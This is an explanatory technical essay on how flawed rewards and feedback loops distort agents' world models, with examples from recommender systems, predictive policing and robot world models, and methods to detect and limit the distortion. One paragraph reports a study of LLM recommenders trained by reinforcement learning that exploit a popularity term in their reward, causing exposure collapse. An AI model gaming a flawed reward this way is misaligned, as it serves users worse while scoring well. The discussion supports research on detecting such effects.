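A recommender is an agent that acts by showing items to users. Its world model is its estimate of what each user likes, and the coverage of that estimate depends on which items the recommender has shown to whom. Clicks are a flawed reward whenever people click on things they turn out not to enjoy.

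The comparison with the delivery robot is imperfect for two reasons. Many recommenders learn to predict clicks and show the items with the highest predictions, so they are predicting their own reward, like the chatbot that predicts approval. Clicks are also only a rough record of what somebody likes, whereas the robot's log recorded every slip correctly.

*Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) reviews over 180 papers on biases in recommender data. Exposure bias arises because users can react only to what they see, so a missing click does not mean they dislike an item. Position bias arises because people tend to click on items near the top of a list, whatever those items are. Popularity bias means that algorithms recommend popular items more than their popularity justifies, which makes those items more popular still.

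Users also bias the data by choosing what to rate. Chen and colleagues describe a survey in which researchers compared people's ratings of randomly selected items with ratings of items people had picked themselves. People tended to pick items they liked and were more likely to rate very good or very bad ones.

A flawed reward can also narrow what a system shows. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026) studies language models trained by reinforcement learning to recommend items. Their reward is the score that a conventional recommender gives each suggestion. Part of that score is the item's average across users, which is the same for everyone. Suppose a hit song averages 5 points and a niche song 2, and personal taste adds or subtracts at most 1. The hit then earns the higher reward for every user, including those whose taste favours the niche song.

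The paper connects this part of the reward to exposure collapse, in which the recommender suggests only a small part of the catalogue. Because the scoring model stayed fixed, the experiments show a flawed reward changing behaviour but do not test what a recommender would learn from the resulting clicks.

### Simulations of the loop

In a simulation, researchers decide what users like, so they can check how well a recommender serves them. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated communities of 100 users and added ten new items in each round. How much each user would enjoy each item never changed. In every round, each user chose the new item with the highest value of

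$$n^{-0.8} \times P$$

where $P$ is the enjoyment the user expects and $n$ is the item's position in the recommended list. An item in second place therefore has to promise 1.74 times as much enjoyment as the first item to win the click, and an item in tenth place 6.3 times as much.

The researchers compared four common kinds of recommender with a random one and an ideal one that had perfect information about what each user would enjoy. They measured how similar two users' choices were by dividing the number of items both had chosen by the number that at least one had chosen. They used the similarity under the ideal recommender as the benchmark, because people with similar tastes should make some of the same choices.

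When the recommenders trained only once, after 50 rounds, users' choices became slightly more similar than under the ideal recommender, then returned to the ideal level. When they retrained in every round after the tenth, all four made users' choices more similar than the ideal recommender did, and the gap kept growing without a matching gain in enjoyment. This suggests that repeated retraining causes the excess similarity, although the recommenders that retrained also started with 10 rounds of data instead of 50.

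Users who lost the most enjoyment relative to the ideal were generally those whose choices had become most like their nearest neighbour's. This fits the idea that the loop harms people with unusual tastes. But a recommender that misestimates a user's tastes could cause both the lost enjoyment and the similarity.

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020), in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, started with about a million real film ratings by 6,040 people. In each of 20 rounds, a recommender produced lists, simulated users picked films from them, and the researchers added those films to the users' histories. With all three recommenders they tried, the recommended films became more popular on average, and the lists covered less of the catalogue.

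A short calculation shows how this bias builds up. Suppose the data contain $D$ ratings, the rated films have an average popularity of $\bar{P}$, and the recommended films are more popular than that by $\theta$. After users add $K$ ratings of recommended films, the average becomes

$$\bar{P} + \frac{K\theta}{D+K}$$

If a dataset holds a million ratings of films with an average popularity of 1,000, one round that adds 6,000 ratings of recommended films with an average popularity of 1,500 raises the overall average by about 3. The next round starts from slightly more popular data, so its recommendations are more popular too. The calculation assumes that recommenders always favour films more popular than those in the data, so it explains how the bias accumulates but not where it comes from.

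The loop affected women, who had given about a quarter of the ratings, more than men. The mix of genres in women's histories moved further from its starting point than men's did, and it became more like the original population's overall mix, where most ratings came from men.

*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) simulated two years of shopping, starting from the real Amazon purchases of 2,191 people. The study tested seven recommenders, retraining them as new purchases came in, and varied the share of purchases that shoppers chose from a list of 20 recommended product categories.

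As shoppers relied more on recommendations, each person's purchases became more diverse, but with most recommenders, shoppers' combined purchases became less diverse. The researchers measured diversity with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when purchases are spread evenly over categories and approaches 1 when a few categories dominate. The average individual coefficient fell by 11% to 35%, depending on the recommender, while collective diversity fell by up to 28%.

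These results are compatible. Suppose three people each make ten purchases, eight of a personal favourite (tea, books or socks) and two of vitamins. A recommender then leads each of them to buy five of their favourite and five of vitamins. Each person's purchases are now evenly split, so the individual coefficient falls from 0.3 to 0. But vitamins now make up half of all sales instead of a fifth, so the collective coefficient rises from 0.05 to 0.25.

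The results differed greatly among the seven algorithms. When shoppers followed every recommendation, LightGCN recommended only the 20 most popular categories, and the similarity between shoppers rose by up to 110%. With NeuMF, the most accurate algorithm, similarity fell by up to 33%, and collective diversity was about the same as without recommendations.

Field evidence on diversity is mixed. Barlacchi and colleagues cite an experiment by Lee and Hosanagar at an online retailer, which also found that recommendations increased individual diversity but reduced collective diversity. Other studies they cite found that recommendations narrowed individuals' choices, for example in music.

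### How much depends on the simulated users

The three simulations make very different assumptions about how people choose.

| Simulation | What decides a user's choice | Personal taste |
|---|---|---|
| Chaney and colleagues | Expected enjoyment and position in the list | Fixed and known to the researchers |
| Mansoury and colleagues | Position in the list | Only in the real ratings at the start |
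| Barlacchi and colleagues | The recommender's score, or a mixture of popularity, past purchases and chance | Only through past purchases |

The simulated users in Mansoury and colleagues' study cannot reject a film because they would dislike it. Even the rating they give depends on how they usually rate films, the film's average rating and chance. Their histories will therefore drift towards whatever the recommender shows, so the drift is weak evidence about real viewers. Real viewers who ignored films that didn't suit them would slow the drift.

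In the Amazon simulation, the formula for shoppers' own choices rewards popular categories, adds a boost for rare ones and includes random noise. It has no term for how much a particular shopper likes a category. Personal habits matter only because 40% of the available options come from the shopper's own history. The researchers acknowledge that the model also leaves out prices, brand loyalty and the desire for novelty.

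All three simulations show that recommenders can concentrate choices on popular items, so this result does not depend on one model of users. The NeuMF results show that this concentration is not inevitable. Only Chaney and colleagues' simulation defines what users would enjoy, so it is the only one of the three that can support the claim that users lose out. They report that their results held under other assumptions about how strongly an item's position affects clicks.

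### Experiments on live services

An ordinary experiment on real users of a live service can miss the effects of the feedback loop. In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to a random group of users and compares them with a group using the old one. Both versions usually learn from the same pool of data, so when one explores more, the data it gathers also improves the other. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) uses the term "symbiosis bias" for the resulting error in the comparison.

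*Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025) describes a related problem with small tests, which take place in a world still shaped by the old system. If a new recommender promoted niche videos to 1% of users, for example, the videos' creators would barely notice and have little reason to make more.

In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) designed experiments to avoid such problems on a short-video platform with billions of users. The most relevant one kept the data from two groups of users separate. One group received ordinary recommendations, while the other used a system that gave videos a better chance of appearing when its estimates of their relevance were uncertain. The researchers trained one model on each group's data, then ran both models in the same system, without exploration. Differences in performance therefore came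 from the training data.

The model trained on exploratory data had lower uncertainty, measured by the disagreement between five versions of it. It also led to greater user satisfaction, and this advantage kept growing over three months. This is the best evidence from a live service that the data a recommender gathers affect both its model and its later decisions.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the ordinary model was wrong, because five versions of a model can agree and still be mistaken. The researchers also used a model that predicts survey answers to estimate satisfaction. The experiment varied exploration, so it cannot show how much harm comes from training on a flawed reward.

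Another experiment tested whether the ordinary system was overlooking good videos. Su and colleagues divided the videos as well as the users into two groups, so that discoveries in one group could not benefit the other. In one group, the system reserved some slots for new or little-watched videos. Once a video received a set number of positive reactions, it no longer qualified for these slots and was ranked like any other.

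In the exploring group, 119% more videos earned over 100 further positive reactions within a week. The numbers that earned at least 10,000, a million and 10 million within three months were each about 50% higher. These videos succeeded without continued help, so the ordinary system had probably been missing many that people would like. But creators in the exploring group also began to make more successful videos, so not all of the increase came from existing videos that the system had missed.

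The researchers found that the ordinary system's predictions were less certain for newer and less popular videos, as one would expect, but about equally certain for active and inactive users. When they hid a random part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks, the number of satisfied daily users fell, and the loss grew over time.

*Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* (2026) reports a two-week test on Spotify's home page with millions of users. It estimates that about 93% of the recommendations shown were for content users would not have discovered otherwise. A recommender with that much influence over what people find also largely determines what it can learn about them.

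*Breaking the Loop* (2026) tests six ways to weaken the loop on YouTube Music's home page, plus one combination, against the same unchanged system. They change what the service finally shows, its training data, the design of its model or how it explores. According to the paper, other parts of the service adapt when the mix of recommended songs changes, and can amplify or cancel the intended effect, so a successful change to one model may do little for the service as a whole.

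### Random and nearly complete records

A company can find out what its recommender has missed by showing people random items. In *KuaiRand*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2022) did this on Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. For about two weeks, they replaced some recommended videos with random ones from a set of 7,583, without telling the users. They recorded 12 kinds of reaction, such as likes and viewing time.

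The resulting dataset contains about 1.19 million showings of randomly chosen videos to 27,285 people, or about 43 each. The recommender's preferences therefore did not affect which of these videos people saw. The data still cover only 0.6% of the possible pairs of person and video. The researchers also kept only people who had seen at least ten random videos, out of more than 200,000 people, so those in the dataset are probably unusually active users.

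Gao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *KuaiRec*, went further and tried to show each of 3,327 videos to each of 1,411 people. Over 15 days, they inserted the videos each person had not yet seen into that person's feed, until they had reactions for 99.6% of the person-video pairs. They then hid parts of this dataset and used the rest to compare eight recommenders, some of which ask users questions before suggesting a video.

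A simple method that always recommends well-liked videos looked good when the visible data favoured such videos, but its results got worse as more of the data became visible. In a more realistic version, where each user could like several videos, the ranking of the methods changed even when the researchers hid data at random. Filling the gaps with predicted reactions only partly solved the problem.

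Parajuli, Vaez Barenji and Ekstrand (2026), in *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems*, asked whether ordinary records identify the best recommender. They ranked about 100 versions of 45 models by how well each predicted ordinary records, then ranked them again using more complete records. They compared the rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and -1 for opposite ones. If there are no ties, the two rankings put a share $(1+\tau)/2$ of the pairs of models in the same order.

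For film recommendations, $\tau$ was at most 0.29 when the aim was to put the most interesting films in the top ten, so the rankings agreed on at most about 65% of pairs. For the Kuaishou videos, $\tau$ was between -0.17 and -0.59, depending on how the researchers set up the comparison. The rankings agreed on about 20% to 42% of pairs, which is worse than chance.

Exposure bias probably explains part of this reversal. In an ordinary test, a recommendation counts as correct only if the user happens to have watched the video. A simple model that uses only average reactions scored 0.65 out of 1 on the nearly complete Kuaishou records and almost 0 on the ordinary ones.

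Parajuli and colleagues suggest other reasons. The Kuaishou data consist of viewing times, which may not suit models designed for ratings, and they do not preserve the order in which people watched the videos. The more complete film data came from only 51 people and may favour popular films, which could have made the two film rankings more alike. The comparison shows that ordinary records can mislead engineers about which model is best, but it does not measure how far a feedback loop had distorted any of the models.

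### Patrols and recorded crime

Predictive policing software uses records of past crimes to decide where to send patrols. In 2016, Lum and Isaac simulated one such program, PredPol, on drug crime in Oakland, California. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reports that the program repeatedly sent police to the same neighbourhoods and that its predictions moved far from the estimated true crime rate.

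Ensign and colleagues explain the result with an urn that contains red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day, the police draw a ball at random, put it back and patrol the matching area. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of that colour. Each colour's share of the balls represents the system's estimate of that area's share of the crime.

If both areas have the same crime rate, the urn's long-run proportions are random and need not be half and half. Their distribution depends on how many balls of each colour the urn started with. If it started with one of each, every split from all red to all black is equally likely.

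Now suppose that a patrol has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in area A and an 11% chance in area B. Dividing patrols in proportion to crime would send 52% of them to B. If a share $x$ of the balls is for B, the probability that the next ball added is also for B is

$$\frac{0.11x}{0.11x + 0.10(1-x)}$$

This is 0.524 when $x$ is 0.5 and 0.908 when $x$ is 0.9. It is above $x$ as long as the urn contains both colours, so B's share tends to keep rising. Ensign and colleagues prove that all patrols go to B in the long run.

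The long-run outcome can take extremely long to arrive. If we ignore chance, the number of balls for B grows in proportion to the number for A raised to the power 1.1. Starting from equal numbers, B would have 90% of the balls only after the number for A had grown by a factor of 3.5 billion. The proof is therefore little help in predicting what a one-point difference in crime would do within a police officer's career. Larger differences speed up the process, and so does discarding old records, because each new ball then counts for more.

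In simulations based on Oakland data, Ensign and colleagues chose where to send patrols by drawing balls from an urn, with each ball representing an area. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing per day. When they paired the two areas with the most recorded crime, the one with more should have received 57% of patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days the system moved towards sending every patrol there.

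Residents also report crimes, whether or not police are nearby. If these reports make up half the weight of the data, the formula from Ensign and colleagues gives the first area 60% of patrols instead of 57%. Reports remove most of the error in this example. But the calculation assumes that people report crime equally well everywhere, and Ensign and colleagues note considerable evidence that they do not.

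The underlying mistake is to count crimes without allowing for the number of patrols. If police visit A 90 times and discover 9 crimes, and visit B 10 times and discover 1, the rate is 10% in both areas, but the raw count makes A look nine times as bad. Like the robot with two slip rates, a model that divided crimes by visits would learn both rates as long as police kept visiting both areas. When Ensign and colleagues discarded records to offset the uneven patrols, the urn moved towards the correct proportions. PredPol's predictions also improved, although they remained noisy.

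In the policing case, the error comes from treating recorded crime as actual crime rather than from a lack of data, since the police have visited both areas. The simulations used two areas and artificial crimes, so they do not show how wrong any police force's estimates were.

### Distorted estimates and changed tastes

When a recommender's estimate of a user's interests changes, those interests may have changed too. Suppose sport falls from 50% of a person's viewing to 10%, and the recommender lowers its estimate of their interest in sport. The estimate is wrong if the person still likes sport but the recommender shows them little of it. If seeing so little sport made them lose interest, the estimate is right, even though the recommender caused the change.

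*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann et al., 2023) distinguishes feedback loops by what a system's decisions change. In an individual feedback loop, the decisions change the person, as when news recommendations shift someone's political opinions. In a feature feedback loop, they change only what the system measures, such as viewing time. In a model feedback loop, they change which data the system trains on next. Several of these loops can operate at once.

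Simulations can rule out changes in taste by keeping tastes fixed, as Chaney and colleagues did. Mansoury and colleagues stress that the drift they found was in users' recorded preferences. Results from live systems are more ambiguous. When Su and colleagues tested a system that explores for six weeks, users reacted positively to 1.25% more topics. The users may have developed new interests, or the system may have found interests they already had.

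Repeatedly showing random items to the same people would help separate the two. Suppose the person in the example finishes 40% of random sports videos in January and 40% in June. Their taste has probably not changed, so a recommender that now predicts little interest in sport is probably wrong. If they finish only 20% in June, their taste has probably changed, but the recommender may not be the cause, because the football season may have ended.

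Researchers could test whether recommenders alter people's tastes by randomly assigning viewers to one of two recommenders for several months and showing both groups the same randomly chosen videos before and after. If the two groups' reactions changed differently, that would be evidence that recommenders do alter tastes. Surveys would be a useful check, since people sometimes finish videos they do not like.

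Existing datasets provide only parts of such an experiment. The random showings that Gao and colleagues collected span about two weeks, which leaves little time for tastes to change. The nearly complete Kuaishou records contain only one combined reaction for each person and video, so they cannot show a change over time. Su and colleagues followed users for three months and assigned them to models trained on different data, but they measured satisfaction with the recommendations. That satisfaction could rise because the model had improved or because users had come to like what it showed them.

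## Ways to detect the distortion

Engineers usually check a world model on recordings they left out of its training. If the agent gathered those recordings too, they have the same gaps as the training data, and a distorted model can pass. Engineers can learn more by testing the model on data from random actions or other policies, by comparing its errors with how often the agent visited each situation, or by checking where several models disagree. These tests can show that a model is skewed, but to find out whether the reward skewed it, engineers have to train copies of the agent under different rewards and compare their world models.

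### Why ordinary validation misses it

Suppose engineers set aside a random tenth of the delivery robot's log. The robot's model has a single slip rate of 0.14, and the faulty sensor keeps 90% of the robot's steps on dry tiles. In the held-out tenth, the robot slips on about 14% of its steps, as the model predicts, and the prediction fails only when the routes change.

| Routes | Predicted slips | Actual slips |
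|---|---|---|
| Usual (10% wet) | 14% | 14% |
| Half wet | 14% | 30% |
| 80% wet | 14% | 42% |

The engineers could find this error in their existing log by scoring wet and dry tiles separately, but only if they suspected that wetness mattered.

A low average error also does not show that a model ranks actions correctly. Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, compare $K$ actions from the same starting point. If $e_j$ is the error in the predicted outcome of action $j$ (predicted minus actual), and $\bar{e}$ is the average of these errors over all the actions, the average squared error splits into two parts:

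$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_j \|e_j\|^2 = \|\bar{e}\|^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_j \|e_j - \bar{e}\|^2$$

A model's prediction error consists of the error shared by all actions and the error in the differences between them. Suppose a wet route takes 20 seconds and a dry one takes 16.8. If the model predicts 30 seconds for the wet route and 26.8 for the dry one, its squared error is 100 on each route, but the agent still picks the faster one. If the model predicts 18 and 18.8 seconds, its squared error is only 4 on each route, but the agent picks the slower one.

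Min and colleagues tested four kinds of world model on four simulated tasks. The shared part of the error was larger in 14 of the 16 combinations. In six of those 14, correcting only the differences improved action choices more than correcting only the shared part, even though it left a larger total error. The reverse held for a fifth model on two tasks, so engineers cannot assume that either part is always the right one to monitor.

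Accurate reward predictions can also mask errors elsewhere in a world model. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) compared five sizes of the world model TD-MPC2 on a simulated running robot. All five predicted rewards about equally well, but those that were worse at predicting the robot's movements generally earned less reward. The largest model had some of the best reward predictions but the worst movement predictions. All five models used the same training recipe and task, so the results are only a warning that a model can predict rewards well and movements poorly.

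### Testing random actions

To test whether a model predicts the effects of some actions poorly, engineers can pick situations from the agent's ordinary runs and have the agent take a random action in each. They then compare the model's error on these actions with its error on the agent's own choices. In a simulator, they can restore the same starting state before each action, as Min and colleagues did, so only the action differs.

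A small sample may be enough to reveal the distortion. If random driving puts the robot on wet tiles half the time, 50 steps will produce about 15 slips, whereas the model predicts 7. If the model were right, 15 or more slips would occur less than 1% of the time.

Prediction error can be misleading because some outcomes are harder to predict than others. Suppose the engineers score each prediction by the squared difference between the predicted probability of a slip and what happened (1 for a slip, 0 for none). Even a perfect model would average 0.09 on dry tiles and 0.25 on wet ones, so it would seem to do worse on random actions because they lead to more wet tiles. Comparing predicted and actual slip rates avoids this problem.

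Models that work with a compressed description of a scene need further checks. Vakalis first tests whether a simple readout can recover the quantity of interest, such as running speed, from the model's description of the current state, and then whether the same readout can detect the effects of actions in descriptions of what actually happened. If either check fails, Vakalis does not interpret a bad score, because the readout could have caused it.

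Three copies of LeWorldModel passed both checks on the running robot, but their predictions of how actions would change its speed were worse than assuming the actions had no effect. The overall change they predicted in the compressed description was roughly in the right direction, so a general measure of error could have missed the problem. Five copies of another model, PreJEPA, had milder errors.

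A few random actions seldom take the agent far from the places it already goes. On a real robot, they can also cause damage.

### Testing other policies

Engineers can reach states farther from the agent's usual behavior by running a different policy for several episodes, such as an earlier version of the agent, a hand-written controller or an agent trained for another task. This idea follows from He and colleagues' finding that MuZero's models were most accurate for policies from the same stage of training.

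He and colleagues measured the error for a policy $\pi$ over $h$ steps as

$$\left| v_h^\pi(s) - \hat{v}_h^\pi(s) \right|$$

where $v_h^\pi(s)$ is the average total reward that the policy really earns from state $s$ and $\hat{v}_h^\pi(s)$ is the model's prediction. This measures what a planner needs to know, but errors in opposite directions can cancel out. The robot's single slip rate is 0.04 too high for dry tiles and 0.36 too low for wet ones, and on its usual routes these errors cancel exactly. Engineers should therefore check individual predictions as well as totals.

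The most useful policy to test is probably the one the agent would adopt if its reward were correct. Engineers can approximate that policy by planning with the corrected reward inside the existing model, then run it briefly under supervision. If the robot's new policy spends 80% of its time on wet tiles, a short run will reveal far more slips than the model predicts, and the engineers will know about the problem before they rely on the policy.

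A good test result under one policy is weak evidence that a world model will be accurate under another. Vakalis tested several models on both task-directed and random actions and found that the pattern of errors depended on the model and on the actions. No type of model was consistently better.

### Mapping errors against visits

Engineers can also divide situations into groups, count the agent's visits to each and plot the model's error against the count. If the error rises as visits fall, missing data are a likely cause. Groups that are too broad can hide this pattern. If the engineers divide the floor into large squares that each contain both wet and dry tiles, the squares may have similar counts and errors even though the model is wrong about every wet tile.

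Measuring the error in rarely visited groups requires observations from them. Where these are lacking, engineers can use warning signals from the model itself. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, tested three such signals in a 350-million-parameter model that they had trained to predict video in 200 simulated tasks:

- **Re-encoding error.** They turned a predicted description into an image and back again, and measured how much it changed.
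- **Instability.** The model refines each prediction in several steps, and they measured how much it was still changing in the later ones.
- **Spread.** They repeated a prediction with different random noise and measured how much the results varied.

Busy scenes raise all three signals, so Hansen and Wang divided each by the typical amount of motion in the task. On about 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with the model's error. (A rank correlation is 1 when two measures put cases in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated.)

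The table shows how well different signals identified two kinds of failure. Each figure is the chance that the signal ranks a failing case above a sound one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Signal | Model ignores actions | Model does no better than repeating the last image |
|---|---|---|
| Re-encoding error | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Instability | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Spread | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Amount of motion alone | 0.80 | 0.93 |
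| Distance from training data | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Number of training images for the task | 0.60 | 0.53 |

The number of training images barely predicted failure, which supports the view that the amount of data is a poor guide to coverage. But the amount of motion predicted the second kind of failure about as well as the three signals did, so the signals' main advantage was in finding models that ignore actions.

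Hansen and Wang argue that these failures are primarily a problem of coverage. In their maps of four tasks, the re-encoding error was concentrated at the edges of the region the data covered, which supports this. However, most of their tests of the signals used familiar tasks, so they are weaker evidence about places far from the data. On ten new tasks, the re-encoding error averaged 3.9. It fell to between 1.0 and 1.5 after they trained the whole model further on 50 recordings of each task, so this signal at least responded to a very large gap in coverage. All the tasks were simulated, and Hansen and Wang leave open whether the results apply to real robots or much larger models.

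### Disagreement among several models

Training several models on the same data with different random starting values can give a warning of the distortion without new observations. The models' predictions usually agree where data are plentiful and may differ where data are scarce.

Suppose five copies of the robot's model have separate slip rates for wet and dry tiles, and the robot has never crossed a wet tile. If the copies start with different wet estimates between 0.1 and 0.9, they will still disagree after training, which alerts the engineers to the missing data. If they all start at 0.10, they will agree. Five models with a single slip rate for all tiles will also agree, at about 0.14, because none of them can distinguish wet tiles from dry ones. Wang and colleagues warn of such "common-mode failure" in systems whose parts share data and representations.

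Experiments confirm that the signal can fail where engineers most need it. Vakalis found that disagreement among the five copies of PreJEPA had a rank correlation with error of 0.68 for task-directed actions, but only 0.03 for random ones. For two other types of model, tested in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions, the correlations were 0.78 and 0.42. Combining disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data improved the signal slightly for PreJEPA and worsened it slightly for the other two. Engineers therefore need to test such a signal on each new type of model before they trust it.

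Disagreement can also fade while the error grows. *Biased Dreams* tracked predictions over 50 steps in the kind of model that Dreamer systems use. When a prediction began in an unfamiliar state, five predictors at first disagreed strongly, but their disagreement soon fell to the level for familiar states, while the error in the predicted positions of the robot's body kept increasing. This is probably because these models tend to drift towards familiar situations, where the predictors agree. An engineer who checked disagreement only at the later steps would see no sign of the error.

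Even a signal that ranks errors well may understate their size. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) examined RWM-U, a world model for a four-legged robot that uses disagreement among five predictors to penalise uncertain plans. At 100 steps, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with error. But only 4.6% of errors were smaller than the standard deviation of the predictions, compared with the 68% or so expected if the disagreement had been the right size.

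Part of the reason is that the software starts all five predictors from their average prediction at each new step, so their differences cannot build up. When Singh let each predictor continue from its own prediction, the share rose to 33%. The five also use the same part of the network to process the robot's recent states, so they can disagree only about information that this part passes on. These results come from ten 20-second recordings of one robot walking in one way.

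### What training data can show about a decision

Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, ask whether the training data alone can show that a model ranks actions correctly. Their method, CURE, combines the model's measured error with how well the data cover each action. It does not rely on the model's own confidence because, they warn, a generative model's confidence can be high even far from its data.

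CURE compares the planner's policy $\pi$ with each alternative of always taking some action $b$, and calculates a certificate:

$$\mathrm{Cert}_b = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{u}_\pi(x) - \hat{u}(x,b)\right] - \hat{\varepsilon}\,\|\hat{\alpha}_b - \hat{\alpha}_\pi\|$$

The first term is the planner's advantage over action $b$ as predicted by the model, averaged over scenes $x$. In the second term, $\hat{\varepsilon}$ is the model's error on held-out data, after removing the part that all actions share. The weights $\hat{\alpha}$ measure how much more often a policy takes each action than it appears in the data. They are needed because errors about rare actions barely affect an unweighted average. CURE classifies the model as fit for planning if the certificate is no more than a small tolerance below zero for every alternative.

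Suppose the robot's planner always takes the dry route, the model predicts that this is better than the wet route by 0.2, and $\hat{\varepsilon}$ is 0.05. If the wet route makes up 10% of the data, the difference in weights is $\sqrt{1/0.9 + 1/0.1} \approx 3.3$. The certificate is then $0.2 - 0.05 \times 3.3 \approx 0.03$, and the decision passes. If the wet route makes up 1% of the data, the difference is about 10 and the certificate falls to about -0.3. The model's ranking may still be right, but there is too little data on the wet route to support it.

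Kim and colleagues tested a version for individual decisions on a simulated robot arm that pushes blocks. They measured regret, which is how much worse an action is than the best one available, scaled so that a random action averages 1. The 22% of decisions that passed had an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. Choosing the same share of decisions by the quality of the generated video would have selected worse ones, with an average regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest.

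This is good evidence that engineers can identify some trustworthy decisions from training data. But the test is conservative, passing only 4% of decisions when 0.5% of the recordings departed from the robot's default action, and 37% when a quarter did. The certificate also tracked regret less closely within a single model (rank correlation -0.40) than across all the models together (-0.67).

CURE relies on assumptions that a flawed reward could break. It assumes that the records include everything that affected both the choice of action and the result. If the robot drives fast in the evening, when the floor is dirty, and its log does not record the dirt, the certificate could support a false belief about speed. CURE also takes the measure of success as given. A decision that passes under a flawed reward may be good only by that reward, so engineers would have to repeat the calculation with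 the true reward.

### Places the agent has never visited

No calculation on existing data can reveal what happens in places the data don't cover. Two floors could be identical except that the robot would slip on 10% of wet tiles on one and 90% on the other. If it never crosses a wet tile, its log could be the same on both floors. Any test that uses only the log must then give the same result for both.

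Engineers can still see from the log that wet crossings are missing, so they know where to look. To learn the wet slip rate, they need a wet crossing, another robot's records or reliable outside knowledge, such as the ratio between the wet and dry rates. CURE has the same limit. It cannot reweight examples of an action if the data contain none, so in that case Kim and colleagues collect new recordings. Testing random actions or other policies provides new observations, but only from the places they reach.

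### Finding out whether the reward is to blame

All these tests could also find a skewed model in an agent with a perfect reward. A robot with a working sensor could still seldom need to use a certain corridor, and its model might be worse at predicting slips there. To attribute the skew to the reward, engineers have to show that the model would have been different with another reward.

Researchers can detect the distortion by training several copies of the agent with the flawed reward and several with a corrected one, keeping the environment, model type and amount of training the same. They then test every copy's world model on the same broad set of situations. The reward has an effect if world models trained under different rewards differ more than those trained under the same reward. Tschantz and colleagues made essentially this comparison when they reversed the preference of their simulated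 bacteria.

For the robot, the copies would settle on slip rates of about 0.14 with the faulty sensor and 0.30 with a working one. Neither rate is right for any tile, so the comparison shows how the reward affects the model, not how accurate the model is. To check that the effect came through the data, the engineers could train a new model on each copy's recordings, without the rewards. If the new models differ in the same way, the difference comes from the data.

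This test takes the most compute, because it requires training the agent many times. It also requires a reasonable idea of the correct reward. If the engineers try several rewards that all discourage wet crossings, the resulting world models may match, and the engineers will miss the shared flaw.

For agents with no explicit world model to compare, *Inverting the Bellman Equation* extracts an implicit one by searching for transitions that would make the agent's value estimates consistent with its rewards. But different models can imply the same values. In a maze, for example, an action's value may indicate how far the next square is from the goal, but not which of two equally distant squares it is. Training the agent on more goals narrows the possibilities. In small grids of four rooms, one goal was enough when movement was predictable, and 20 were enough when the agent sometimes teleported.

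If too few goals are available, the extracted model keeps part of the search's initial guess. Two agents could then appear to share a belief only because the engineers started both searches from the same guess. Repeating the search from several guesses would show which parts of the model come from the agent.

*General agents contain world models* (2025) recovers a model from an agent's policy alone. The method is meant to prove that a capable agent has learned the real environment to within some error, not to recover the agent's own beliefs, so it is less suitable for finding false ones.

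## Ways to limit the distortion

The most direct way to limit the distortion is to gather observations from the places a flawed reward leads the agent to avoid. Engineers can do this before the agent has a task or alongside its normal work. If they cannot collect new data, they can give more weight to the rare observations in their log. These methods, like correcting the model directly, reduce the errors that the changed data causes in the model. Cautious planning instead makes a wrong model less likely to lead to bad decisions. Repairing the reward stops the agent from avoiding the wrong places, but it does not always correct the model.

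### Exploring before the task is known

In reward-free exploration, an agent first explores without a task reward. Designers then give it a reward, and it plans using the data it gathered. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) requires the resulting policy to be nearly optimal even if an adversary chose the reward. A flaw in the task reward cannot skew the data, because the agent gathers them before it has that reward.

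Such a strong guarantee takes a lot of data. According to the paper, the agent must visit every "significant" combination of state and action often enough, which roughly means every combination that some policy can reach reasonably often. The delivery robot would have to cross many wet tiles, whatever its later job. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) aims to reduce the error in the estimated value of every policy under every reward. It cites a method for environments with a linear structure that needs on the order of $d^3H^6/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, where $d$ is the number of features, $H$ is the length of an episode and $\varepsilon$ is the loss that designers will accept. Doubling the length of an episode multiplies this figure by 64.

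For neural-network world models, engineers can use a method such as Plan2Explore, which sends the agent to places where several models' predictions differ. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (Rigter, Jiang and Posner, 2023) extends this approach to agents that must work in many environments, such as a robot that serves several buildings. The paper's method, WAKER, collects more data in the environments where it estimates the world model's error is largest.

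They justify this with a limit on how much reward an agent can lose by planning in an imperfect model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, then for every reward function,

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{4\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi^{\text{expl}}}\left[\mathrm{TV}(\hat{T}, T)\right]$$

The total variation distance (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities that the model $\hat{T}$ and the real environment $T$ assign to the same set of outcomes. The average is under $\pi^{\text{expl}}$, the policy that encounters the largest model errors. No reward appears on the right-hand side, so a model that passes this test is safe for planning under the true reward, even if designers only work out that reward later.

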